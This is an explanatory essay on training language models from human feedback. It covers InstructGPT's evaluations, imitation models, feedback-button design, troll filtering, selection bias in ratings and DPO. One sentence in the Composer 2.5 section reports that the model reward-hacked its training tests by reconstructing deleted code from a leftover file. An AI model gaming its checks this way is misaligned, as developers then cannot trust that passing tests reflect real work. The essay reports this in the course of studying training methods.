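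The table also shows why combining win rates from different comparisons is risky. Raters clearly ranked the supervised model above GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, yet InstructGPT beat both about equally often, which would suggest that they were equally good. The 67 percent estimate for the Reddit summaries depends on the same kind of reasoning and is equally rough.

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for part of the improvement. Raters ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, the supervised models, and the models also trained with PPO. Each step made a significant difference. A company could therefore get some of the benefit by paying people to write about 13,000 good answers, without collecting any comparisons, but raters would still prefer the fully trained model to the supervised one nearly three times out of four.

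The choice of examples mattered too. FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, such as classifying a text or answering a question about it. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Raters judged the resulting models about as good as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and worse than the model trained to imitate 13,000 answers from OpenAI's own raters. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Much of InstructGPT's advantage probably came from training on the kinds of requests it would later receive.

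### Whether the test favoured InstructGPT

The test prompts favored InstructGPT because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which were rarely written as instructions. The results did not change significantly, although the models whose PPO training included pretraining text did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

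The raters were another possible source of bias, since the people who had taught the models also judged them. The second group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so it is unlikely that the models had merely learned the quirks of particular individuals. But both groups came from the same companies, so the comparison did not test whether a different kind of rater would agree.

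The customers did not represent the public either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people those employees knew.

### What tuning did not give the small model

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, offers a plausible explanation for the result. It describes the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. Feedback training used less than 2 percent as much computing and data as pretraining, so it could teach the model little that was new. On this view, a small model can learn to do what people ask but still lacks the knowledge that a larger model gained from pretraining.

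Scores on standard tests fit this explanation. The table shows results for plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT at both sizes. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 | 175B InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing the sensible continuation of a text (% correct) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0: reading comprehension (F1) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
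| DROP: reading passages and calculating from them (F1) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| Translation from French to English (BLEU) | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| SST: judging whether a text is positive or negative (% correct) | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful answers (%) | 31.2 | 29.7 | 28.4 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative answers (%) | 19.3 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 68.9 |

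F1 measures how closely an answer matches the expected words, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models saw six sample questions with answers before each TruthfulQA question and no examples in the other tests.

The 1.3B InstructGPT model scored below the 175B GPT-3 on every test except TruthfulQA, often by a wide margin. Tuning made it much better at judging sentiment, where untuned GPT-3 of the same size was not far above chance, but worse at reading comprehension and translation. The large untuned model was better for translating from French, whichever model raters preferred on average. Some losses were much smaller with worked examples. On DROP, the 175B InstructGPT model scored 33.3 with examples, close to untuned GPT-3's 35.3.

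TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In human evaluations, the larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than GPT-3, but the 1.3B model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size. By the automatic scores in the table, the 1.3B model also gave slightly fewer truthful answers, but it gave many more that were both truthful and informative, because about 12 percent of the untuned model's answers were true but uninformative.

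The pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into PPO seems to have made the 1.3B model less truthful. A version trained without that text gave truthful answers 54.6 percent of the time, almost twice as often as the standard version, but scored 19.9 on translation, compared with the standard version's 25.8. At this size, the developers could protect some of the model's older abilities only by giving up much of the gain in truthfulness.

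In the same paper, InstructGPT's answers to tasks such as summarising a text from the prompt contained invented facts 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The researchers had too little data to break this down reliably by model size, so they combined the models of all sizes. The 21 percent figure is therefore not a result for the smallest model alone, which may have done worse than the average.

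*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) includes a test in which size mattered far more than tuning. Models had to remove offensive words from a sentence with the help of written feedback. The 1.3B InstructGPT model succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.5 percent for the untuned 175B GPT-3. The 175B InstructGPT model scored 35.6 percent, so tuning did not help the large model.

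### Good style and wrong answers

Raters can prefer an answer because it is well written and fail to notice that it is wrong. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) demonstrates this with models of 1.5B to 13B parameters fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, most of them taken from conversations that users had posted online. The training used only imitation, without rewards or comparisons, so the experiment is better evidence about raters than about RLHF.

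About 70 workers on Mechanical Turk compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70 percent of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But training on the broad collection of ChatGPT answers did not improve the original models' scores on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes lowered them.

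"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" gives an example in which both ChatGPT and a small model explain the difference between two reinforcement learning methods. Both answers give an overview, then a list, then a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the small model's is wrong throughout. A rater without expertise would have had to look up the methods to find this out, and the workers earned about $15 an hour for comparing answers. Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming questions from the human evaluation because they did not expect the workers to judge them reliably.

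More imitation data did not raise the ratings much, but a larger starting model did. The small models could also learn a narrow skill. One trained on about 6,000 made-up factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, all in the style of a particular test, improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's raters were less likely to be fooled because they had to mark invented facts and put truthfulness first in the final evaluation. But length affected ratings in the Reddit experiment, so the form of an answer can influence even carefully supervised raters. People who vote between chatbots on a public website are unsupervised and probably check less. A small model's high win rate is therefore more convincing with evidence that its answers were correct.

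### Whether users come back

Chai Research, a company that runs chatbots for entertainment, tested small models on its own users instead of paid raters. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company combined two 6B models and one 13B model into a single chatbot. The system picked one of the three at random to write each reply, based on the whole conversation, including what the other two had written.

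Chai randomly assigned new users to the blend, one of its component models or OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion parameters according to the paper. The researchers then measured retention, the share of these users who returned on a given day, and engagement, based on the time they spent in conversation. The blend did better than GPT-3.5 on both.

The three small models had higher engagement than GPT-3.5 only when Chai mixed them, perhaps because users enjoyed the variety. Used alone, each had clearly lower engagement than GPT-3.5. Businesses often care most about engagement data, but these results do not show that a small tuned model beats a large one.

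Chai had also prepared the small models for this purpose by fine-tuning them on conversations and using a reward model to choose among several candidate replies. Lu and colleagues describe no similar preparation for GPT-3.5, which they could use only through OpenAI's paid service. Their account of the experiment gives the size of each group as 5,000 users in one passage and at least 10,000 in another, and it reports the main results for day 20 in the text but day 30 under the chart. The summary figures have no margins of error.

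Longer conversations may not be better ones. Ouyang and colleagues had warned that a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which its users may not want. Retention and time spent are good measures of how entertaining a chatbot is but poor measures of whether its answers are correct, and a user who gets what they need quickly may count as less engaged.

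### Composer 2.5 and the comparison with large tuned models

Most people now use models that have already been extensively fine-tuned, so a comparison with an untuned model is less useful than it was in 2022. Buyers are more interested in whether a cheaper specialised model can replace an expensive general one. Composer 2.5, which the coding company Cursor released in May 2026, came close to doing so for programming.

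*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports results from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On its index of programming tasks, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63. GPT-5.5 scored 65 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67, each at a very high reasoning setting and in its own company's coding tool. When those two models ran in Cursor's tool, Composer 2.5 scored higher than both. On average, a task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 with Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

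According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the fast mode costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A slower mode, which the company describes as equally intelligent, costs a sixth as much.

Composer 2.5 is not small in the way the 1.3B InstructGPT was. It is based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and has 1.04 trillion parameters, though its mixture-of-experts design uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of the two rival models, so the comparison shows a difference in price and performance, not in size.

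Composer's performance also owes much to training other than human feedback. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85 percent of the model's total computing went into Cursor's own training. By comparison, OpenAI's feedback training used less than 2 percent as much computing as pretraining. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, many of them artificial. In one type of task, Cursor had a model remove a feature from a working program and then trained Composer to rebuild it, using automatic tests to determine the reward.

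Cursor found that the tests were open to reward hacking. In one case, Composer 2.5 found traces of the deleted code in a leftover file and worked out part of the answer from them.

Some of the training used feedback in words, but it came from Cursor's training system, not from users. If the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, the system inserted a reminder listing the available tools just before the mistake. The reminder made the wrong choice less probable, and the system then trained the model to give similar probabilities without it. This addresses the problem that one mistake among hundreds of steps barely changes a single reward given at the end of a long task.

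Composer 2.5 supports a different claim from InstructGPT's, that heavy investment in one kind of work can bring a cheaper model close to the best general models at that work. The scores come mostly from automatic tests, so they do not show which model programmers would prefer.

### How much a smaller model saves in use

A smaller model saves computation on every answer. Generating each token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the 1.3B model needs about 2.6 billion operations per token and the 175B model needs about 350 billion, or about 135 times as many.

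The 120-word email from the first section, at about 160 tokens, takes the small model about 416 billion operations and the large one 56 trillion. One petaflop/s-day is enough for about 208 million such emails with the small model, or 1.5 million with the large one. A few-shot prompt adds to GPT-3's computation because the model must also process the examples. A 500-token prompt would need 175 trillion operations, about three times as many as the email, unless the system stores the result and reuses it for later requests.

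| Model | Parameters used per token | Operations per token | Parameters held in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B InstructGPT | 1.3 billion | 2.6 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Chai's blend | 8.3 billion on average | 17 billion | 25 billion |
| Composer 2.5 | 32 billion | 64 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| 175B GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350 billion | 175 billion |

By this count, Chai's blend needs 21 times fewer operations per token than a 175B model. Lu and colleagues report nearly the same ratio, but their figures come directly from parameter counts and leave out the replies that the system generated and discarded. If it generated four candidates for every reply shown, the advantage would fall to a factor of about five, before counting the reward model used to choose among them.

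Larger models also need more memory to run. OpenAI stored its models' parameters at 2 bytes each, so the 1.3B model takes up 2.6 gigabytes and fits easily on one graphics processor. The 175B model takes up 350 gigabytes and needs at least five processors with 80 gigabytes each. Composer 2.5 uses fewer operations per token than GPT-3 did but has to keep about six times as many parameters in memory. Running it would be expensive for a developer with few users, because the hardware costs the same whether or not anyone is sending requests.

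## How thumbs and comments are collected from users, 2022–2026

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT in November. OpenAI published no paper on how it trained ChatGPT. Meta described its feedback buttons, released many of the conversations and paid raters to check users' feedback, so BlenderBot 3 is the clearest example of how button presses become entries in a dataset.

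### The button, the menu and the comment box

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States, where every message from the bot had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic or ignoring the user, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and "other". After the user picked one, the bot apologised with a prewritten message and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The user could then type a comment as the next message in the chat.

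The menu had no option for length, so one person who received the 120-word email from the first section might choose "ignoring me" and another might choose "other". A comment would make the complaint clear, but Meta did not use the comments when it later trained on this feedback.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) covers the first 15 weeks of data, which include 2.8 million messages from the bot. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 2.3 percent of these messages and a thumbs-down to about 2.2 percent. Although 31 percent of users gave at least one rating, only 19 percent of conversations contained one. Google's coding assistant and Meta's later chatbot with heart reactions received feedback far less often. Visitors to a research demonstration were probably more willing to help than people with work to finish.

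Some services instead show two answers to the same request and let the user choose the better one, which produces the kind of data that InstructGPT's raters supplied. A single careless click can matter a great deal if developers use the votes to rank models. MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* reports that on one of the more robust platforms, which used expert raters, researchers changed which models came top by removing the 83 most influential of 2,575 votes. Many influential votes looked like mistakes, perhaps from clicking on the wrong answer. The researchers suggest also asking voters how confident they are.

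### What was wrong with the forms

By 2025 most popular AI products had a thumb button, but many of the feedback forms it opened were poor. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 products and features as of March 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and several of eBay's own tools. Eight had no way to give feedback on the AI. The researchers recorded how the other 32 worked, then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to judge 12 of them against a list of usability criteria.

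Many products hid the buttons until the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. Some phone apps accepted only complaints, while the web version of the same product also accepted praise. Forms across the sample almost always accepted negative feedback but accepted positive feedback less often or in less detail, so the forms cause part of the imbalance in the data.

Some of the reasons users could choose from were jargon, such as "overactive refusal", and the employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Some forms allowed only one reason per answer. Others left out bias and harm, or put them in a separate reporting process that users might never find.

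Frik and colleagues then built a clickable mock-up of a better form. It had thumbs, eight optional reasons, an optional comment box and a thank-you message with a link for withdrawing the feedback within six seconds. They tested it in one-hour video interviews with 13 eBay users in the United States, aged 36 to 70. Each participant imagined a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, with one of four eBay features and talked through how they would report it.

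Participants mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives, and one said five stars had "too many shades of gray". They readily used the thumbs for unhelpful answers. When the problem seemed more serious, some looked for a "report" option or customer support instead, because they took the thumbs to be just a vote. A dataset of thumb ratings may therefore miss some of the worst answers. Participants also disagreed about whether a thumb referred to the answer on the screen or to the whole feature, and most did not realise they could choose several reasons at once.

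The researchers recommend visible thumbs with a label such as "Share feedback", six to eight plainly worded reasons including "Other", and an optional comment box. They advise against requiring details, since people who don't want to explain may leave without sending a thumb at all.

These are sensible conclusions about whether people understand a form, but the study did not measure whether the new form attracts more ratings or whether a model trained on those ratings improves. eBay funded the research, employed two of its authors and plans to use a version of the design, although the researchers from outside the company ran and analysed the user tests.

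### What the developer stores with a rating

A thumbs-down is of no use for training without the answer it refers to, and the answer often makes no sense without the request. For the email, a useful record would contain roughly the following:

| Item | In the email example | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The request for 50 words, the 120-word draft and any earlier messages | The draft is too long only because the user asked for 50 words |
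| Rating and reason | Thumbs-down, "ignored instructions" | A program can count and sort these |
| Comment | "Too long" | It says which instruction the model ignored |
| Model version | The version that wrote the draft | A newer version may no longer make the mistake |
| User code | A random number in place of a name | Many odd ratings from one person suggest carelessness or mischief |
| Time and device | Tuesday, on a phone | Phone and web forms may ask different questions |

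Users usually cannot tell how much a company keeps when they give feedback. Frik and colleagues found that most products did not explain what happened to feedback, who would see it, or whether the company received one answer or the entire conversation. Notices, where they existed, usually appeared after the user had pressed the thumb, and in some products the company had already received the vote by then. "Learn more" links tended to lead to general privacy pages that rarely mentioned feedback.

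Many of the 13 participants expected eBay to receive the exchange that led to the problem. Only two mentioned that it might also receive information they had not typed, such as their location or purchase history.

The lack of explanation matters most to people who have opted out of training on their chats. A company can treat a thumb press as permission to use that one conversation, or it can apply the opt-out to rated conversations as well. The button looks the same either way, so users have to check the company's terms. Meta put the choice on BlenderBot 3's chat page, where users could untick a box labelled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research" if they did not want Meta to record a conversation.

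Companies also use feedback for purposes other than training. According to *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), a summary by the software vendor ZenML, a team at OpenAI combined message ratings with support tickets, social media posts and data on user behaviour. Language models sort this material into shared categories, and a separate step groups similar complaints to reveal new problems. A complaint about long emails could lead to a new product setting without being used in training.

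### Removing personal data and abuse

A developer has to remove personal information from conversations before using or publishing them. Meta told BlenderBot users in its terms not to enter any, and it also removed identifying details before showing the conversations to raters, training on them or releasing them.

Abuse is harder to deal with, because deleting it would also delete useful examples. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5 percent of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations met this threshold. Raters judged 23 percent of the human messages in the adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 5 percent in the rest.

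The researchers kept many of these exchanges but, in experiments with a small version of BlenderBot, replaced the bot's unsafe replies with polite suggestions to change the subject. They also trained the model not to make such suggestions in harmless conversations, since it would otherwise have started avoiding ordinary topics. In the most hostile test conversations, the share of safe replies rose from about 60 percent to 99.6 percent, with little loss of quality elsewhere by automatic measures.

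People who are rude to a chatbot can still rate it honestly. Raters approved of 81 percent of the messages that users had liked in adversarial conversations, compared with 92 percent in other conversations. Discarding every rating from rude users would therefore remove many honest ones.

### Telling helpers from trolls

Some people give false ratings on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to find them in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a small program to label messages as safe or unsafe, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users, about ten per user. "Helpers" always labelled correctly, while ordinary "trolls" gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time. When half of the users were trolls, about 40 percent of the labels were wrong.

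The most successful filter worked in four steps:

1. It divided the labelled messages into several parts.
2. It trained a program on all the parts but one and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. It repeated this until every message had a prediction.
3. If too many of a user's labels disagreed with the predictions, it removed everything from that user.
4. It removed any remaining labels that disagreed with the predictions.

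One disagreement might come from an honest mistake or a difficult message, but eight out of ten probably don't. The table shows the final program's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, with errors on safe and unsafe messages counting equally.

| Filter | Helpers only | Half trolls, usually wrong | Half trolls, labelling at random | Half trolls, passing off subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
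| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Removes suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Removes suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Removes both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Even perfect removal left an error rate of 8 percent against ordinary trolls, because the program then had less data to learn from. The combined filter came fairly close, at 12 percent, and raised the error rate by only one percentage point when there were no trolls.

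Filtering failed against the last kind of troll, which Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls". These users submit only abuse that contains no obvious swear words and mark all of it as safe. The data then contain no correctly labelled examples of such abuse, so the filter has nothing to compare the false labels with. One filter made no difference, and the others gave worse results than no filtering.

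Real ratings gave a more modest result. Xu and colleagues trained reward models on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of BlenderBot 3, and tested them on messages where three raters agreed. Accuracy was 80.7 percent with all the ratings and 82.0 percent after they removed users whose ratings looked unreliable. A reward model trained on only about 23,000 judgements from raters reached 88.8 percent, but the test favoured the raters' data because raters had also decided the correct answers. Adding the filtered user ratings to the raters' judgements raised accuracy to 89.2 percent.

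Filtering by user works only if the developer can tell which ratings came from the same person and that person has left enough of them to show a pattern. The developer can use a random code instead of a name, but the method doesn't work if ratings are completely anonymous. In the eBay interviews, most participants were not very concerned about sending their user ID with feedback, and some wanted eBay to have it so the company could contact them.

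The simulated trolls also acted independently. People who coordinate their ratings can plant false content in a model by repeatedly rewarding answers that contain it.

### Why the ratings look worse than the answers

Even if everyone rates honestly, the average rating can be badly wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,000 please the user and 2,000 do not. If happy users leave a rating 1 percent of the time and unhappy users 10 percent of the time, the chatbot receives 80 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. Only 29 percent of its ratings are positive, although 80 percent of its answers pleased the user.

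This is selection bias. If q is the true share of good answers and unhappy users are k times as likely to leave a rating as happy ones, then

share of thumbs-up = q / (q + k × (1 − q))

With q = 0.8 and k = 10, this gives 0.8 / 2.8, or 29 percent. More data does not help, because a million answers would produce 8,000 thumbs-up and 20,000 thumbs-down, which is still 29 percent thumbs-up.

Ratings can still show whether a chatbot is improving, as long as k stays the same. If the share of good answers rises from 80 to 85 percent, the share of thumbs-up rises from 29 to 36 percent. But a redesigned button can change k and make an unchanged model appear better or worse.

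In the BlenderBot 3 data, about 48 percent of users' ratings were thumbs-up, while raters judged 83 percent of all the bot's messages to be good. Selection bias accounts for about 15 of the 35 percentage points between these figures, because the messages that users rated were worse than average. Raters also judged samples of those messages, and their judgements, weighted by how many ratings of each kind users gave, imply that about 68 percent of the rated messages were good. The other 20 points come from users and raters disagreeing about the same messages. By majority verdict, raters judged about half of the messages that users disliked to be good.

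This comparison depends on how the raters' verdicts are combined. In an earlier check on a smaller version of the bot, Shuster and colleagues counted a message as disliked if any of three raters disliked it. By that stricter standard, the raters agreed with 79 percent of users' dislikes and 70 percent of their likes.

### Correcting for people who do not rate

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a much larger gap for a commercial chatbot, whose ratings suggested a quality of 34 percent, against a "recovered true quality" of 83 percent. By the formula above, unhappy users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as happy ones. The paper attributes the figures to *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which is a document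 that discloses an invention so that nobody else can patent it. Because Morandi co-wrote both works, the figures are not independent evidence. The 83 percent also appears to be an estimate from a correction method, since it is described as "recovered".

The correction starts by grouping conversations by topic. A program turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists, and another program finds clusters among the lists. The method then estimates quality within each group and averages the estimates, weighting each group by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings.

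Suppose 8,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are about cooking and 2,000 are about tax. Users rate 1 percent of the cooking answers and 10 percent of the tax answers. If 90 percent of the cooking answers and 40 percent of the tax answers are good, cooking gets 72 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, and tax gets 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down. Overall, about 54 percent of the ratings are positive, because most of them are for tax answers. Weighting each topic by its share of traffic gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 percent, the true share of good answers.

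This works only if happy and unhappy users within a topic are equally likely to leave a rating. Otherwise, the true quality cannot be calculated from the data, because there are three unknowns (quality, and how often each kind of user rates) and only two observations. In the earlier example, users rated 2.8 percent of answers, and 29 percent of the ratings were positive. Those numbers could equally well come from a chatbot with 80 percent good answers whose unhappy users rate ten times as often as its happy ones, or from a chatbot with 29 percent good answers whose users all rate equally often.

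Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add two assumptions from outside the data: that happy users rate about 7 percent of the time, and that unhappy users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. They allow both figures to vary considerably between topics, and suggest that a company can adjust these starting values using its own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

The researchers tested the method on a public collection of chatbot answers with quality scores from OpenAI's GPT-4, and simulated the users' ratings. The clustering program could not place about half of the answers in any group, so they dropped those, leaving 10,232 answers in 18 groups. The true share of good answers was 62.5 percent. The table shows each estimate's error in percentage points when unhappy users in a group could be up to 1, 3, 10 or 30 times as likely as happy users to leave a rating.

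| Highest ratio of unhappy to happy rating rates | Plain average | Grouping by topic | Grouping with the added assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

When unhappy users rated more often, grouping alone helped only a little. The added assumptions helped much more, but they made the estimate considerably worse than the plain average when happy and unhappy users rated equally often. The paper's abstract obscures this by giving the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points across the whole range, although the results show that it starts at 2.5.

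In 50 further simulations with a highest ratio of 10, the method's 95 percent range always contained the true value. But the ranges were typically about 40 percentage points wide, so a company could rarely use them to tell whether its chatbot was mediocre or good.

The simulation's conditions also favored the method. The happy users' rating rates were spread evenly between 2 and 12 percent and averaged exactly the 7 percent the method assumed. Real rates are often far lower. The simulated users always gave a thumbs-up to a good answer and a thumbs-down to a bad one, whereas BlenderBot's users and raters often disagreed. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that they assumed honest feedback and that coordinated manipulation remains an open problem.

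They recommend checking the estimate against a small set of conversations that people have judged. A company could also have raters judge a random sample of the answers that users did not rate, which avoids guessing how often unhappy users complain. Xu and colleagues did this with 6,207 unrated messages from BlenderBot 3, and the raters judged 82.5 percent of them good.

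## Training on single good-or-bad ratings, 2023–2026

The standard reward model is trained on two answers to the same prompt, because its loss depends only on the difference between their scores, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating covers only one answer. A developer can find a second answer to complete the pair, train a classifier to predict the rating, train the policy on single ratings with a method such as KTO, or train it to imitate only the approved answers. Most experiments on these methods simulate the ratings by converting comparisons or quality scores from public datasets, so their data are more orderly than the ratings real users leave.

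### Completing the pair

In the email example, the user asks for 50 words, gets 120 and presses thumbs-down. If the user asks again and approves a 50-word draft, the developer has a pair of answers to the same request, one approved and one rejected. Otherwise, a stronger model can write the second answer, perhaps with the user's complaint in its prompt.

The developer could train a reward model on such pairs and then run PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both steps. Their method, DPO, trains the policy on the pairs directly by reducing this loss:

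loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- x is the request, y_w the approved email and y_l the rejected one.
- π is the probability that the policy in training gives to an email.
- π_ref is the probability under the model it started from, which stays fixed.
- β controls how closely the policy stays to that starting model.
- σ is the logistic function, as in the reward model's loss.

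The derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. For any reward r, the policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the request, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is far too large to compute. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

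Both emails answer the same request, so they have the same Z(x), which cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. DPO's loss is therefore the ordinary reward-model loss, with each email's score replaced by β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for that email and the starting model's, so the policy also serves as its own reward model.

Before training, both log ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the 50-word email eight times as probable as before and the 120-word email a quarter as probable, the log ratios become 2.08 and −1.39. Their difference times β is 0.35, and the loss falls to 0.53. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get larger updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. They tested models with up to 6 billion parameters, and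 DPO did at least as well as PPO.

With a single rated email there is nothing to subtract, so the unknown Z(x) stays in the formula. Methods for single ratings have to compare the answer with something else.

DPO also depends on the second answer being better in the way the user wanted. Liu and colleagues had a strong model rewrite answers that users had complained about. The rewrites were not necessarily better than what the strong model wrote without seeing the complaint. Training on the feedback improved results on MT-Bench but not on a harder benchmark.

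Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such disappointing results partly to the language models that judge them. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B resolved 53 percent of complaints when given the feedback and 26 percent without it, yet an AI judge preferred the versions written without feedback. On planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when given feedback, the judge picked the corrected answer just 54.6 percent of the time. The figure was 34 percent on real complaints, but human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on which of those complaints had been resolved. Developers who use a language model to choose the better answer in each pair may therefore label many corrected answers as rejected.

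The two answers in a pair can also be too close in quality for a model to learn anything from comparing them. According to *SeaPO* (2025), DPO performs worse when both answers may be correct. Adding deliberate errors to the rejected answers improved DPO's average result by almost four points.

### Predicting the thumb

A classifier needs no second answer. It reads the request and the email and outputs p, the probability of a thumbs-up. Training reduces the binary cross-entropy:

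loss = −[ s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p) ]

Here, s is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. If the classifier gives the 120-word email a 70 percent chance of approval, the thumbs-down produces a loss of −log 0.3, or 1.20. At 20 percent, the loss would be −log 0.8, or 0.22. The trained classifier can then serve as the reward model.

A model trained on ratings of single answers may not be able to rank two answers to the same request, because a rating may reflect the topic or an earlier part of the conversation. Han and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of comparisons by randomly keeping one answer from each pair and labelling it good or bad. Their classifier was about 3 percent less accurate at predicting preferences than a standard reward model trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. This is encouraging, but the good and bad answers came from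 the same mix of requests, which is rarely true of real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Approval may also be very rare, as with the hearts in Meta's chatbot. Meta raised their share from about 0.1 percent to 10 percent in its training data. If a developer does this by keeping every message with a heart and about one in 111 of the others, the classifier will overestimate how often users give hearts. The odds of a heart in the training data rise from 1/999 to 1/9, a factor of 111, so dividing the predicted odds by 111 recovers the true odds.

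| Classifier's prediction | Predicted odds | Odds divided by 111 | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.009 | 0.89% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.081 | 7.5% |

The correction preserves the order of the answers, so a developer who only wants to pick the best of several drafts can ignore it. But it can change how two models' average scores compare. Suppose every answer from one model scores 50 percent, while half of another model's answers score 90 percent and half score 10 percent. Both models average 50 percent before the correction, but afterwards the first averages 0.89 percent and the second 3.8 percent. The choice of scale also matters when a developer adds the prediction to other rewards.

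Most people who like an answer give no feedback, and resampling doesn't fix this. Treating every answer without feedback as bad therefore adds many false negatives to the data. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model a positive signal, such as copying an answer, as the product of two hidden variables, whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act. Separate parts of their model estimate the probability of each.

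Suppose the model estimates that a user has a 60 percent chance of liking an email and a 20 percent chance of copying it if they like it. The user then has a 12 percent chance of copying the email and an 88 percent chance of not copying it. In 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of all cases, the user likes the email but does not copy it, so an uncopied email still has a 48/88, or 55 percent, chance of being good. Training counts it as 55 percent good and 45 percent bad, and updates this estimate as the model improves.

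Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets with simulated user actions. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true preferences that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Unmarked answers count as bad | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.79 |

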